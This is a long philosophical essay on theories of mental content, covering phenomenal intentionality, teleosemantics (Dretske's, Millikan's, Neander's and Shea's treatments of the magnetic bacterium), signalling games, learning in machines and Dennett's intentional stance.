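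Searle's treatment of one of his own examples adds to the difficulty. He imagines that everyone who wants water has a certain brain configuration, but that some people with it cannot become conscious of the desire because of how their brains are built. He says that something is merely blocking their awareness, since the same configuration produces conscious desires in others. Someone who took the imaginary pill could say the same about the grammatical principles of everyone who hadn't. Searle can answer that nobody has such a pill, but then whether a state has content seems to depend on what happens in other people's heads.

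Even if we know which states are accessible, there is a further problem. Schröder (1995), in *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle*, objects that actual consciousness preserves aspectual shape but potential consciousness does not. A sleeping man's belief could give rise to a thought with the right shape, but it doesn't follow that the belief has that shape while he sleeps. In a 2024 book, the philosopher David Pitt drew the natural conclusion that if only consciousness can give a state content, then a mere capacity for conscious thought has none.

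### The case from experience

Searle attributes aspectual shape to consciousness largely because he thinks nothing else could provide it. Other philosophers argue that experience already has content. They call this phenomenal intentionality, the intentionality a state has because of what it is like to be in it. David Bourget and Angela Mendelovici, who defend the theory, distinguish three claims in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016, revised May 2026). The weak claim is that some intentional states are of this kind. The moderate claim, which most defenders hold, is that all other intentional states get their content at least partly from such states. The strong claim is that all intentional states are of this kind.

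Horgan and Tienson (2002) ask the reader to consider seeing a red pen on a table. The red looks like a property of the pen, which looks to be at a certain place in a room. It doesn't seem to be a bare sensation that the mind then interprets. They conclude that the experience is already about something, and they develop the point with what they call phenomenal duplicates, two creatures whose experiences are exactly alike throughout their existence:

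1. Someone sees a picture hanging crooked. Their duplicate, which might be a brain in a vat, has an experience exactly like it.
2. The experience determines what it would take for things to be as they appear. There must be a picture there, and it must be crooked.
3. The two would also seem to themselves to check it in the same way, for instance by holding a level to the frame, and might seem to discover that it was a hologram.
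4. So they share the contents of their perceptions. The argument has assumed nothing else about the duplicate, so experience alone must determine these contents.
5. They also share many beliefs, because there is something it is like to accept that things are as they look, and to think about things out of sight.

The duplicate may never have had any contact with pictures. Horgan and Tienson therefore reject every theory that bases all content on causal or historical connections with the world. They accept that the two perceptions differ in one respect, since the accuracy of each depends on which picture, if any, its owner is looking at.

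Brian Loar had defended a similar position. Bourget (2019), in *Relational vs adverbial conceptions of phenomenal intentionality*, counts him among the most influential critics of attempts to explain intentionality by causes and functions. Loar distinguished being directed at something from referring to it. In his view, the thoughts of a brain in a vat purport to refer even if there is nothing for them to refer to. He agreed that reference depends on relations to the world, but held that a thought's inner content determines which relations count.

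The argument is strongest for perception, where it is hard to imagine having exactly the same experience without things seeming exactly the same way. Opponents can still reject step 2. *Truth and Content in Sensory Experience* (Mendelovici, 2023) reviews a book by David Papineau, who holds that the conscious features of an experience don't by themselves make it true or false. Brie Gertler raised a different objection to a related argument. Even if the same experience always comes with the same content, the content might explain the experience, and many philosophers do hold that an experience is a state with a certain kind of content. At most, the argument supports the weak claim, since some intentional states might have nothing to do with experience.

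Mendelovici and Adam Pautz argue more directly against what the encyclopedia calls tracking theories, which explain content by causal, informational or historical links to things in the environment. On these theories, an experience of red should represent whatever it tracks, such as a surface's disposition to reflect light of certain wavelengths. But a tomato looks as if a simple quality covers its skin, not as if it has a disposition to reflect light. If the experience represents that quality, tracking theories give the wrong content. And if no surface has the quality, then nobody's ancestors ever tracked it, so appealing to a longer history wouldn't correct the content.

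A tracking theorist can reply that experience represents the reflecting surface without revealing its nature, much as people thought about H₂O for centuries before anyone knew chemistry. This may be right about what the experience refers to, but it doesn't explain why the surface appears in that particular way, which is the problem of aspectual shape again. Woodward, another defender of the programme, sees the mismatch as a sign of a deeper problem, that causal relations alone cannot make one thing be about another. Mendelovici and Bourget argue that consciousness does better than causal relations, since nobody seems able to conceive of a reddish experience that doesn't represent redness.

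Kriegel also argues from thoughts about things that don't exist. Someone can think about Bigfoot, but nobody can stand in a relation to what isn't there. He infers that thinking about something isn't a relation to it. Thinking about Bigfoot is a way of thinking, and he suggests that what it is like to think in this way makes it a thought about Bigfoot. This fits Brentano's observation that only the thinker need exist. Pautz and Bourget, who also defend the programme, disagree. They think that experience does relate us to something, such as abstract properties.

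### Abstract thoughts and beliefs at rest

The theory is less convincing for thoughts that seem to have little felt character. Horgan and Tienson reply that these thoughts have more of it than we notice. "Visiting relatives can be boring" may be a remark about paying visits or about the relatives who come to stay. The words sound the same in our heads either way, but the experience of hearing them changes with the meaning. They also think the thought that rabbits have tails feels different from the corresponding thought about collections of undetached rabbit parts.

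Robert Wilson used introspection to check whether his thoughts had a distinctive feel. When he thought that George Bush was President, images from a televised speech came to mind. He wandered around the room, had the same thought again, and noticed nothing distinctive. A thousand-sided figure and a million-sided one look like the same circle in the imagination, though thoughts about them differ. Mendelovici once suggested that any felt difference between two such thoughts would have to come from their contents, because the images match. People disagree about whether there is a felt difference, and introspection hasn't settled it.

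The programme's defenders disagree about this too. Loar, Bourget and Mendelovici think that the felt character of thought is too limited to determine all its content. Loar holds that thoughts get their content from perception, through their connections with one another. This is plausible, but it weakens a main argument for the programme, which is that only felt differences can explain why we think about rabbits rather than undetached rabbit parts. The argument fails if thoughts don't feel different enough. Pautz points out that if they do, and no physical facts could determine the difference, then consciousness isn't physical. He therefore objects to basing the theory on this argument.

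Beliefs that a person isn't currently thinking about have no felt character. Searle treats them as capacities for conscious thought. But someone may regularly have sincere egalitarian thoughts and still treat women as inferior, and we would naturally say this person has unconscious sexist beliefs, whatever conscious thoughts they are disposed to have. Galen Strawson, Pitt and Mendelovici take the more radical view that beliefs a person isn't currently thinking about have no content. Strawson writes, "To have a belief is not to be in any contentful mental state." The dispute is partly verbal, since most of them agree that people are disposed to have conscious thoughts.

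Kriegel later proposed that an unconscious state has whatever content an ideal interpreter would assign to it, where the interpreter is perfectly rational and knows all the other facts. This covers the sexist's beliefs better, because the interpreter can take behaviour into account. But the interpreter has to be conscious for the proposal to support the programme. If unconscious interpretations needed further interpretation to have any content, the series would never end unless some state had content of its own. This explains why a theory of this kind needs such a state, but not why the state has to be conscious.

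### Unconscious perception

The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz studied patients with damage to the visual cortex who say they see nothing in part of their visual field. When he asked them to guess, some could point to a light there far more accurately than chance, an ability called blindsight. It seems natural to say that something in such a patient's brain represents where the light is, and misrepresents it when the patient points to the wrong place.

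Unconscious influences also appear in people without brain damage. James Lackner and Merrill Garrett (1973) played a different recording into each ear and asked listeners to attend to one. The listeners could report only superficial features of the other, such as whether the speaker was a man or a woman. Yet its content affected how they understood ambiguous sentences in the recording they were following. Searle could say that they were faintly conscious of the second recording, as we usually are of the feel of our shirts. That is harder to say of the blindsight patients, who deny seeing anything.

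Searle classes blindsight as another case of blockage. This requires the patients' brain states to be of a kind that normally produces conscious vision, but some visual processing may never produce it in anyone. Researchers attribute part of the control of reaching and grasping to the dorsal stream, and the encyclopedia lists this pathway's states among the apparently unconscious representations in cognitive science. If the patients rely on states that are never conscious, those states haven't been blocked from becoming conscious.

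Defenders of phenomenal intentionality have three other options. Kriegel extends his ideal interpreter account to these states. Bourget, Pitt and Sam Coleman, who returned to the subject in a 2025 paper, allow that some of them might involve experiences we are not aware of. This protects the theory but makes it very difficult to test, since a patient's sincere denial would no longer be evidence that there was no experience. Mendelovici denies that the states are intentional at all. She and Horgan's group point out that both sides agree about how the states work, what they track, and how useful it is to treat them as representations.

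Her answer is consistent, but explaining error was one of the main things a theory of content had to do, and a state that guides the hand to a light, but sometimes to the wrong place, allows for error. On her view, the state has merely failed to do something useful, like a stomach that doesn't digest. This seems to overlook that different states of the visual system correspond to different places, and that the hand moves accordingly. The evidence from blindsight doesn't prove that these states have content in her sense, but it does show that much of what we expect content to do can happen without any experience that the patient can report.

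### What selection could do if the view is right

If the moderate version of the theory is right, natural selection and learning can produce content only by producing conscious beings, and everything else that has content would get it from their experiences. Selection might explain why there are conscious animals and why their experiences are mostly accurate. But it would not be part of what makes those experiences about anything, and a conscious creature with no history of selection would still have experiences with content.

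Dennett uses a spider to show what follows from Searle's view. Suppose neurophysiologists find one state of its nervous system that varies with the position of a fly in the web, and two others that correspond to the best and second-best routes to the fly. They would be tempted to say that these states represent the fly and the routes. On Searle's view, this is literally true only if spiders are conscious, and he admits he has no idea whether grasshoppers or snails are. Dennett asks how the scientists are supposed to know whether spiders are. Searle's view could be true even if nobody could find this out, but the scientists' explanation of how the spider catches the fly would be equally good whether or not the spider is conscious.

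None of this rules out explaining consciousness by selection. Some philosophers think that having an experience just is tracking something in the right way. Bourget and Mendelovici note that a tracking theory and the phenomenal intentionality theory could then both be true. A history of selection might produce consciousness and content together. Horgan and Tienson cannot accept this, because they think that what an experience is like depends only on what goes on inside the head, though its causes may lie outside. So even if all content depends on consciousness, showing that optimisation is not enough for content requires a further argument that it is not enough for consciousness.

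## Teleosemantics: content explained by selection and learning

Teleosemantic theories hold that a representation's content depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. Their defenders don't have to settle first whether those systems are conscious. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) allows that unconscious states can represent in the fullest sense.

Papineau keeps the natural idea that meaning depends on interpretation, but he treats interpretation as a kind of action. This avoids a regress in which each interpreting thought needs another thought to interpret it. Vervet monkeys in Kenya have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up when they hear the eagle call and look down when they hear the snake call. A monkey that looks up has interpreted the call as a sign of an eagle, whatever it is thinking,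 if anything. The call is true if there is an eagle, because looking up is the appropriate response to eagles. Papineau then has to explain what makes a response appropriate without mentioning anyone's purposes.

### What a heart is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but its function is to pump, even though doctors find the sound useful. The usual explanation is that pumping helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, which helps explain why hearts exist, while the sound made no such difference. An effect that explains a thing's existence in this way is called its selected-effect function. The philosopher Karen Neander gave an exact definition in 1991: the function of a part is to do whatever earlier parts of the same type did that contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors and thereby caused natural selection to favour the genes that produce the part.

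Functions in this sense, like Millikan's natural purposes, can belong to things that can't perform them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a damaged pineal gland that fails to secrete melatonin. If a part's function were just some of the things it can do now, we couldn't say that the gland was malfunctioning. Some philosophers who reject the historical definition reply that "abnormal" only means statistically unusual. But the function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, even though nearly all of them die without doing so.

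The selection history also has to be fairly recent. Selection once favoured the forelimbs of a penguin's ancestors for flight, but nobody thinks a penguin's flippers are malfunctioning because it can't fly. Several theorists therefore base a trait's function only on the selection that has recently maintained it.

Functions make error possible because a mechanism whose function is to produce a certain state when food is near may also produce it when there is no food. Saying that a mechanism is "supposed to" do something means only that earlier mechanisms were copied because they did it, and Searle denies that facts of this sort amount to a norm. Even if they do, a failing heart malfunctions without being false, so a theory of content still has to identify which functions involve representation and explain how such a function assigns one condition to a state rather than another. The main theories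 do this differently, as the example of a bacterium shows.

### Dretske and the magnetic bacterium

The American philosopher Fred Dretske began with indication, the natural sense in which smoke means fire. If a state indicates a condition, then in the right background circumstances the condition is certain to hold when the state occurs. Nothing can indicate falsely, so to allow for misrepresentation, Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it has the *function* of indicating, since it can fail to perform that function.

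In 1986 he tested the proposal on marine bacteria that cannot tolerate the oxygen near the sea's surface. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards, so a bacterium that swims along it towards magnetic north arrives in sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held above the bacterium can lead it up into water with enough oxygen to kill it.

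Dretske had been looking for a natural example of a mistake, and this is one only if the function of the magnetosomes is to indicate where there is less oxygen. If their function is instead to indicate the direction of the surrounding magnetic field, they work perfectly even beside the bar magnet, and the bacterium dies because the field no longer leads downwards. Selection doesn't seem to favour either description, since the magnetosomes indicated the low-oxygen water *by* indicating the field.

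A second sensor wouldn't remove the difficulty. If the bacterium also detected dim light, the combined system might have the function of indicating "magnetic north or dim light". Dretske concluded that determinate content requires the ability to learn any number of new ways of detecting the same distant thing, so that there is no fixed list of nearby cues that the state could represent instead. The bacterium has no such ability, so on this view it doesn't clearly misrepresent anything. The requirement also seems to exclude the perceptual abilities animals are born with, and by 1988 Dretske appears to have dropped it as a general condition on content.

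### Millikan's consumers

Millikan's theory starts from what happens to a signal after something has produced it. A representation stands between a producer and a consumer, and selection or learning has shaped the two to cooperate. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, states the theory in a definite form. A state R represents a condition S if:

1. a producer has the function of helping a consumer by producing R when S obtains;
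2. the consumer has the function of bringing about some effect; and
3. the least detailed Normal explanation of how consumers have brought about that effect mentions S.

Millikan uses "Normal", with a capital, as a technical term. A Normal explanation describes how a thing performed its function on the occasions when it did, even if those occasions were rare. For example, the presence of an egg is a Normal condition for sperm. The explanation must also be the "least detailed" one. An explanation of how hearts have circulated blood has to mention oxygen, a closed circuit of vessels and regular electrical impulses, but it leaves out where the impulses come from and the constancy of gravity.

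In the bacterium, the magnetosomes are the producer, and the consumer is whatever propels the cell in the direction they set. Swimming that way helped the bacterium's ancestors because it took them to water with less oxygen. Reaching magnetic north would not have helped them if the water there had been full of oxygen, so Millikan holds that the magnetosomes represent the direction of less oxygen. In a 1991 passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she remarks that it makes no difference to the consumer whether the magnet points to magnetic north or to the North Star. When somebody holds a bar magnet over the bacterium, the magnetosomes misrepresent the direction of less oxygen.

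Different orientations of the magnetosomes correspond to different directions toward less oxygen, much as different dances correspond to different locations of nectar. Millikan requires only that the correspondence has held often enough for consumers to benefit from it, whereas Dretske's strict indication has to hold every time.

Millikan's theory may put too much into the content. The bacterium's ancestors also needed the sea to be liquid, and it would be odd if the magnetosomes represented that. Several interpreters answer that only conditions specific to a signal belong to its content, and the sea has to be liquid whichever way the magnetosomes point. Conditions that vary are harder to exclude. Swimming down helped only when the sediment contained no poison, so the content might be "less oxygen and no poison this way". Millikan has replied to similar examples that a producer can have the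 function of signalling a condition only if it is sensitive to cues that carry information about that condition. The magnetic field carries information about oxygen but not about poison. This seems to be a good reply, but it depends on the producer, so her theory isn't simply about consumers, and she has herself rejected the consumer-only reading.

Paul Pietroski described a case where Millikan's theory gives a stranger result. The kimu are imaginary colour-blind animals. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red, and they enjoy it so much that they climb the nearest hill every morning to see the sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and selection favours the mutation only because the climbers avoid them. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means that there are fewer snorf in that direction, and nothing in the animal's head represents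 red. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would walk into a group of them to get to a red flag.

Millikan accepts the result. She argues that a state need not represent its cause, because otherwise no animal could represent food as nourishing, which is not a visible property. Carolyn Price adds that avoiding snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing something red. That may be true, but avoiding snorf isn't obviously the kimu's reason for climbing.

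### Neander's causes

Neander's own theory of content gives the answer that Pietroski wanted. She holds that sensory systems have the function of responding to certain things, meaning that those things cause the system to do something. A sensory state represents whatever the system was selected for responding to by producing that state. The kimu's visual system was never sensitive to the absence of snorf, so selection can't have favoured it for responding to that. It does respond to red things, so the state represents red.

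She adds a second clause to handle the nearby causes that troubled Dretske. A visual system responds to a chair by responding to the light that the chair reflects, so selection favoured both responses. But it favoured the response to the light as a means of responding to the chair, not the other way round, so the state represents the chair.

Oxygen doesn't turn a magnet, so on this theory the magnetosomes cannot represent oxygen. If they represent anything, it is something magnetic. The second clause suggests that they represent the direction of the Earth's field, since the bacterium responded to the field immediately around it as a means of responding to the Earth's. The bar magnet would then cause an error about the direction of the Earth's field, not about oxygen.

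The difference between the two theories is clearer if we imagine moving the bacterium to the southern hemisphere, where the Earth's field slopes upwards out of the sea floor. The bacterium would follow the field to the surface and die. On Millikan's theory, its magnetosomes would misrepresent where there was less oxygen. On Neander's, they would represent the Earth's field correctly, even though following it killed the bacterium. Neander could also say that they represent nothing, because she offers her theory only for sensory perception.

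This restriction protects her theory from some objections. Thoughts about tomorrow aren't caused by tomorrow, for example, but they aren't sensory states, so her theory doesn't have to explain them. Todd Ganson raises a difficulty within perception, where animals judge distance from visual cues that correlate with distance but aren't caused by it. The main attraction of her theory is that it fits vision science, where researchers generally assume that the brain represents the surface features of things before anything that lies behind them.

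### Shea's task functions

The theories so far were mostly built around simple signals. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, takes his examples from psychology and neuroscience, and he doesn't require a system to divide neatly into a producer and a consumer. He first asks which of a system's achievements call for an explanation in terms of representation. His answer is its task functions, which he defines in stages:

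- An outcome is *robust* if the system produces it in response to a range of different inputs and in a range of external conditions.
- An outcome is *stabilised* if natural selection, learning from feedback, or its contribution to an organism's own survival has led the system to go on producing it.
- A *task function* is an outcome that is robust and either stabilised or intended by a designer.

A system performs such tasks by using relations between its internal components and the world. Shea calls these relations exploitable and discusses two kinds: correlation, and structural correspondence like that between a map and a landscape. For example, certain cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when the rat is in particular places, and cells that tend to fire together correspond to places that are close together. The rat uses this pattern to work out routes.

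A component correlates with many conditions, so Shea needs a way to choose which of them it represents. It represents a condition if its correlation with that condition plays an "unmediated" role in explaining how the system performs its task. A correlation is mediated if it explains success only with the help of another correlation. For instance, a bacterium's magnetosomes align with the Earth's field, but to explain how this alignment leads the bacterium to suitable water, we must add that the field slopes towards such water.

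Under Shea's definition, Dretske's bacterium has no task function, so its magnetosomes represent nothing. They are its only guide to low-oxygen water, so it doesn't reach that water in response to a range of inputs, and the outcome isn't robust. For the same reason, the definition excludes a plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes. If the plant also responds to light, the outcome is just robust enough.

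Real magnetic bacteria are more complex than the philosophers' version. According to the American Society for Microbiology's *How Magnetotactic Bacteria Power Biomedical Innovation*, some of them need a little oxygen, and the magnetic field helps them stay between the oxygen-rich water near the surface and the oxygen-poor water below. Such bacteria also react to oxygen. Since they have two kinds of input, they might have a task function after all, and their magnetosomes might represent the direction of suitable water.

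Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, objects to the step that chooses between correlations. All the correlations are objective, and in her view nothing in the world makes one more direct than the others. We prefer the explanation that mentions fewer facts, but our preference cannot give a bacterium's state its content. Shea holds that facts about what explains what are as objective here as in any other science. He can add that he means the explanation of success, not the order of physical causes. If the task is to reach suitable water, a correlation with suitable water does explain success more directly. But that depends on describing the task as reaching suitable water rather than as swimming along the field, which also helped the bacterium's ancestors.

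Egan goes further and argues that the correlations alone could explain the behaviour. For her, saying that a component "represents" something is a convenient gloss. Shea thinks that she thereby concedes everything he needs, and that they disagree only about a label.

| Theory | What fixes the content | What the magnetosomes represent | Is the bacterium in error beside the bar magnet? |
|---|---|---|---|
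| Dretske (1986) | What the state has the function of indicating | Nothing determinate | Not clearly |
| Millikan | The condition that explains how consumers succeeded | The direction of less oxygen | Yes |
| Neander | The cause that selection favoured responding to | The direction of the Earth's field, if anything | Yes, but about the field |
| Shea | The correlation that directly explains how the system performs its task | Nothing if they are the only guide; otherwise perhaps the direction of suitable water | No in the first case; perhaps in the second |

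These theorists disagree about which part of the bacterium's evolutionary history matters, though they could agree about every physical detail of the bacterium and everything that happened in that history.

### An alarm that is usually false

One might expect selection to favour signals that are mostly true. It need not, because the costs of different mistakes can be very unequal. Suppose that a predator is nearby on 5% of occasions. An animal's alarm state occurs on 95% of those occasions, and on 20% of the occasions when there is no predator. The animal flees whenever the state occurs. Each flight costs 1 unit and always works, and failing to flee from a predator costs 100. In 10,000 occasions we would expect:

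| | Predator | No predator |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 475 | 1,900 |
| **No alarm** | 25 | 7,600 |

Only 475 of the 2,375 alarms, or one in five, are true. The animal loses 2,500 units to the 25 missed predators and 2,375 to the flights, so its mean loss is 4,875 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.49 per occasion. An animal that always fled would lose 1 each time, and one that never fled would lose 0.05 × 100 = 5 on average. Selection will therefore favour the animal with the alarm over both others, although its alarms are usually false.

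Selection would favour this animal even over one that is right more often. An animal that never raised the alarm would be right 95% of the time, because there is usually no predator. The animal with the alarm is right only 81% of the time, but its losses are a tenth as large. Fleeing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a predator is above 1%. That chance is 20% after an alarm and about 0.3% without one, so the animal does well to flee only after an alarm.

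On Papineau's account, such an alarm can still mean that a predator is near. He discusses a similar case, in which vervets give the eagle call for clouds and aeroplanes far more often than for eagles. Looking up at a cloud is wasted effort, he argues, so the call has helped monkeys only when there was an eagle. It therefore represents that an eagle is present, and the other calls are false. This fits Millikan's definition well but not strict indication, since the alarm never made a predator certain.

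The alarm could still mean only "there may be a predator", in which case most alarms are true. Papineau's point counts against this reading, because animals gained from fleeing only when there actually was a predator. But the point isn't quite decisive, because fleeing at every alarm was worthwhile only given the risk that a predator was there, which was one in five.

False beliefs can also lead to success. In another of Papineau's examples, a thirsty monkey sets out for a stream that has dried up, and happens to find a pool on the way. The monkey gets water, but the belief hasn't done its job of directing the monkey to water in the stream. Papineau compares this to a case where an insect's camouflage delights a child, and the child's laughter scares off a hungry bird. The insect survives, but not because the camouflage hid it.

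The theory does require some alarms to have been true, since otherwise fleeing would never have helped. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that this kind of requirement is a serious fault in theories such as Dretske's and Millikan's, because our experiences of colour might always be wrong. The alarm calculation doesn't answer this objection, because it shows only that most uses of a signal can be false.

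### Signals that start without meaning

The alarm already had a connection with predators. A simple game shows how a signal can acquire such a connection when it had none. The American philosopher David Lewis introduced games of this kind in 1969, and Brian Skyrms later studied how they develop through evolution and learning. The smallest version works like this:

1. The world is in one of two equally likely states, A or B.
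2. A sender sees which state it is and sends one of two signals, X or Y.
3. A receiver sees the signal but not the state, and performs one of two acts. One act is right for A and the other for B.
4. Both players get a payoff of 1 if the act is right, and nothing if it is wrong.

If the players choose at random, the act is right half the time and the average payoff is 0.5. The sender and receiver each have four possible fixed rules. Under two of the sender's rules, the signal is the same whatever the state. Of the 16 combinations, 12 also earn 0.5 on average, because the sender ignores the state or the receiver ignores the signal. Two earn nothing, because the receiver always chooses the wrong act. The remaining two earn the full payoff of 1. In one, X goes with A and Y with B, and in the other it is the reverse. Lewis called these two combinations signalling systems.

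Players can reach a signalling system without understanding the game. Suppose the sender has an urn for each state, containing one ball marked X and one marked Y, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, containing one ball for each act. Each player decides what to do by drawing a ball from the relevant urn. After a success, each puts the ball back with another of the same kind. At first, the balls in each urn are equally likely to be drawn. Then, by luck, X succeeds a little more often in state A than in state B. This makes the sender more likely to use X in state A, and the receiver more likely to respond to X with the act that suits A, so the difference grows. Mathematicians have proved that in this game the process leads to a signalling system with probability 1. Which of the two possible systems emerges depends on chance events early on.

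Skyrms measures the information in a signal by how much it changes the probabilities of the states. For a signal m and states s, the amount in bits is

Σ P(s|m) log₂ [P(s|m) / P(s)].

At the start, each state has a probability of 0.5 with or without the signal, so the signal carries log₂(0.5/0.5) = 0 bits. In a signalling system, the signal makes one state certain and so carries log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit, which is all the information needed to distinguish two equally likely states.

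Nobody assigned the signals a meaning, and the players need no thoughts about A or B. But the result depends on the set-up: the players' interests coincide, the states are equally likely, and whoever describes the game has already decided what the states are and which acts suit them. If one state occurred 95% of the time, players who always chose the act that suits it would earn 95% of the full payoff without useful signals, and a population can get stuck doing this.

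There is also more to meaning than information. By Skyrms's measure, the alarm that was true one time in five carries about 0.2 bits, but that figure doesn't explain what makes a particular alarm false. Shea and two colleagues therefore added a second kind of content to these models. It depends on how a signal earns payoffs in different states once behaviour has settled into a stable pattern, so a signal that means A can be sent falsely in state B. On this view, signals mean nothing at the beginning, even if a lucky guess earns a payoff, because no process has yet stabilised their use.

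Senders and receivers are not easy to identify inside a brain. Peter Godfrey-Smith observes that any neuron's firing in a large network could count as a signal, as receiving a signal or as sending another. Artiga, in *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations*, thinks that the choice is often empirical. For example, neuroscientists disagree about whether the occipital face area, which is involved in recognising faces, passes its results to the fusiform face area or the other way round. Some patients with damage to the occipital area can still tell that something is a face, which some researchers take as evidence against the first view. Artiga proposes extending signalling games to networks with many connections and feedback loops, which the simple picture of one sender and one receiver doesn't cover.

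### Learning, and what it could give a machine

A signalling game can describe many generations of animals or two individuals learning in an afternoon, and most defenders of teleosemantics allow that learning creates functions, as natural selection does. Dretske applied this idea to machines. A coin tester gets its function from the people who make and use it. But he thought that if a machine's own learning gives one of its internal states control over its movements because of what that state indicates, the state's function no longer comes from the designer. On this view, an artefact could acquire original intentionality through learning.

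A warehouse robot, for example, might slip on wet floors. It has hundreds of internal states, and its engineers haven't assigned a meaning to any of them. One state occurs when the floor reflects a lot of light. The robot tries different speeds at random, and a learning rule strengthens whatever it did before a run without a fall. Eventually that state makes the robot slow down. The state now has this effect because it was correlated with wet floors, though the engineers may not know it exists.

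Shea reached a similar conclusion about artificial neural networks in earlier work. As a network learns from examples and feedback, its internal activity forms clusters, and he argues that the clusters represent the properties of the examples that caused them to form. He thinks this also explains why people usually acquire the concept of a doorknob by encountering doorknobs, a fact that puzzled Fodor and is surprising if a concept's history has nothing to do with its content.

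One objection is that the robot's content still depends partly on the engineers' purposes, because they chose the learning rule and decided that falling was bad. Dretske can answer that they decided what would count as success, but didn't decide which state would represent wet floors, or that any state would. This seems right, but it shows only that nobody gave the state its particular content, not that other minds played no part in producing it.

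Fodor objected to the appeal to learning itself. In his 1981 book, Dretske proposed that a state gets its content from what it indicates during a learning period, and that if anything else causes the state afterwards, the result is an error. Fodor replied that nothing marks the end of this period. A child who calls a fox a dog may have finished learning the word and made a mistake, or may still be learning it. If we say that learning ended just before the fox appeared, we are relying on our own opinion about what the word means. Fodor added that what would have happened during the lessons also matters. If a fox had turned up then, it would have had the same effect, so the child was learning to respond to dogs or foxes all along.

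Dretske later required that an animal be able to go on learning new ways to detect the same thing, but this raises a related difficulty. Barry Loewer pointed out that learning stops at death, so there is a complete list of the cues the animal ever learned to use, and its state might have represented the items on that list. Dretske could appeal to cues the animal might have learned had it lived longer, but Loewer wasn't sure this would work. Slater likewise argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that learning doesn't give Dretske the possibility of misrepresentation he needs.

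A theory based on functions can avoid the question of when learning ends. Suppose a bright lamp shines on a dry floor while the robot is still learning. The robot slows down but gains nothing, because it wouldn't have fallen anyway. Slowing down has prevented falls only on wet floors, so on an account like Millikan's the state already misrepresents the floor as wet. Dretske can't easily say this, because his strict definition requires that the state never occur without a wet floor while it is being recruited. Godfrey-Smith (1992) concludes in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, but that parts of its failure suggest a way towards a better theory.

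Many artificial networks have a clear end to learning, because engineers decide when to stop changing the parameters. This is of limited help to Dretske's theory, which holds that errors begin only when learning ends. A network gives many wrong answers during training, and training works by correcting them, so the theory cannot explain what is being corrected.

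## Dennett's view that all intentionality is derived

Dretske hoped to show that a machine could acquire original intentionality by learning. Dennett thinks that not even people have it. In his view, human thoughts get their meaning from natural selection much as a robot's internal states get theirs from its engineers. His argument draws on his account of what it is to have beliefs.

### The intentional stance

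Dennett describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to it. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed. Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, gives the example of a smoke alarm, which we expect to sound when there is smoke even if we don't know what is inside it. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purposes, and predict that it will act on them. If someone throws a brick at a man, he will probably duck, because he sees the brick and doesn't want it to hit him. Nobody could predict this by tracing the light from the brick to his eyes and the signals from his eyes to his muscles.

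Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argues that these predictions succeed because behaviour contains patterns that exist whether or not anyone notices them. On his view, beliefs are therefore more than a useful pretence, even if having them amounts to being predictable in this way.

His test for a real pattern is whether it allows a shorter description. Imagine a picture made of 900 dots in black and white stripes. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If nine dots are the wrong colour, we can describe the stripes briefly and then list the nine exceptions, at about 10 bits each. If a random quarter of the dots are wrong, such a list would be longer than 900 bits, but a more efficient code needs only

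−¼ log₂ ¼ − ¾ log₂ ¾ ≈ 0.81 bits per dot,

or about 730 bits in all. The stripes are still a real pattern. If half the dots are wrong, the cost rises to 1 bit per dot, so describing the stripes saves nothing and the pattern has gone.

Dennett applies this to mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, one with exactly three turns on or stays on, and all others turn off or stay off. A large enough arrangement of cells could work as a computer that plays chess. We could predict what it will do by applying the rule to trillions of cells, or by working out White's best move. The second method is riskier, since the program might play badly, but it takes far less work. Dennett thinks we save work in a similar way when we predict that the man will duck. Astrologers also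 describe elaborate patterns, but those patterns don't reliably predict events.

Dennett calls this view mild realism. It allows two interpretations of the same person to be equally good. Brown and Jones might both predict most of what Ella does, but only Brown predicts that she will kill herself. If she does, Jones can treat his mistake as noise, as Brown does with his own mistakes about what she orders for dinner. If their predictions are equally accurate in the long run, Dennett holds that no further fact makes one of them right about her beliefs. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far this is realism, and proposes a stricter test based on the length of the shortest program that could interpret the physical system as having the pattern.

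The reply answers the charge of pretence, but it doesn't show that everything with the right pattern has thoughts. Searle would deny that the chess-playing grid understands chess, however well we can predict its moves.

Millikan raises a different problem by asking why we should expect the pattern to continue. Suppose a few ink marks on the visible corner of a sheet of paper resemble the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. We would expect the rest of the sheet to resemble the rest of Stockholm only if we thought it was a map. Similarly, a few sensible actions give us reason to expect more only if something has shaped the creature to act sensibly. So she thinks the intentional stance depends on the design stance, and that rational creatures are essentially products of selection. Dennett also appeals to selection when he explains what particular states mean.

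### The coin tester in Panama

In 1985 Dennett suggested to Fodor that they discuss misrepresentation using the example of a coin tester that accepts a worthless slug. Fodor answered that the example was irrelevant, because Searle was right that such artefacts have only derived intentionality. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* argues that the example is relevant, because people's intentionality is derived too.

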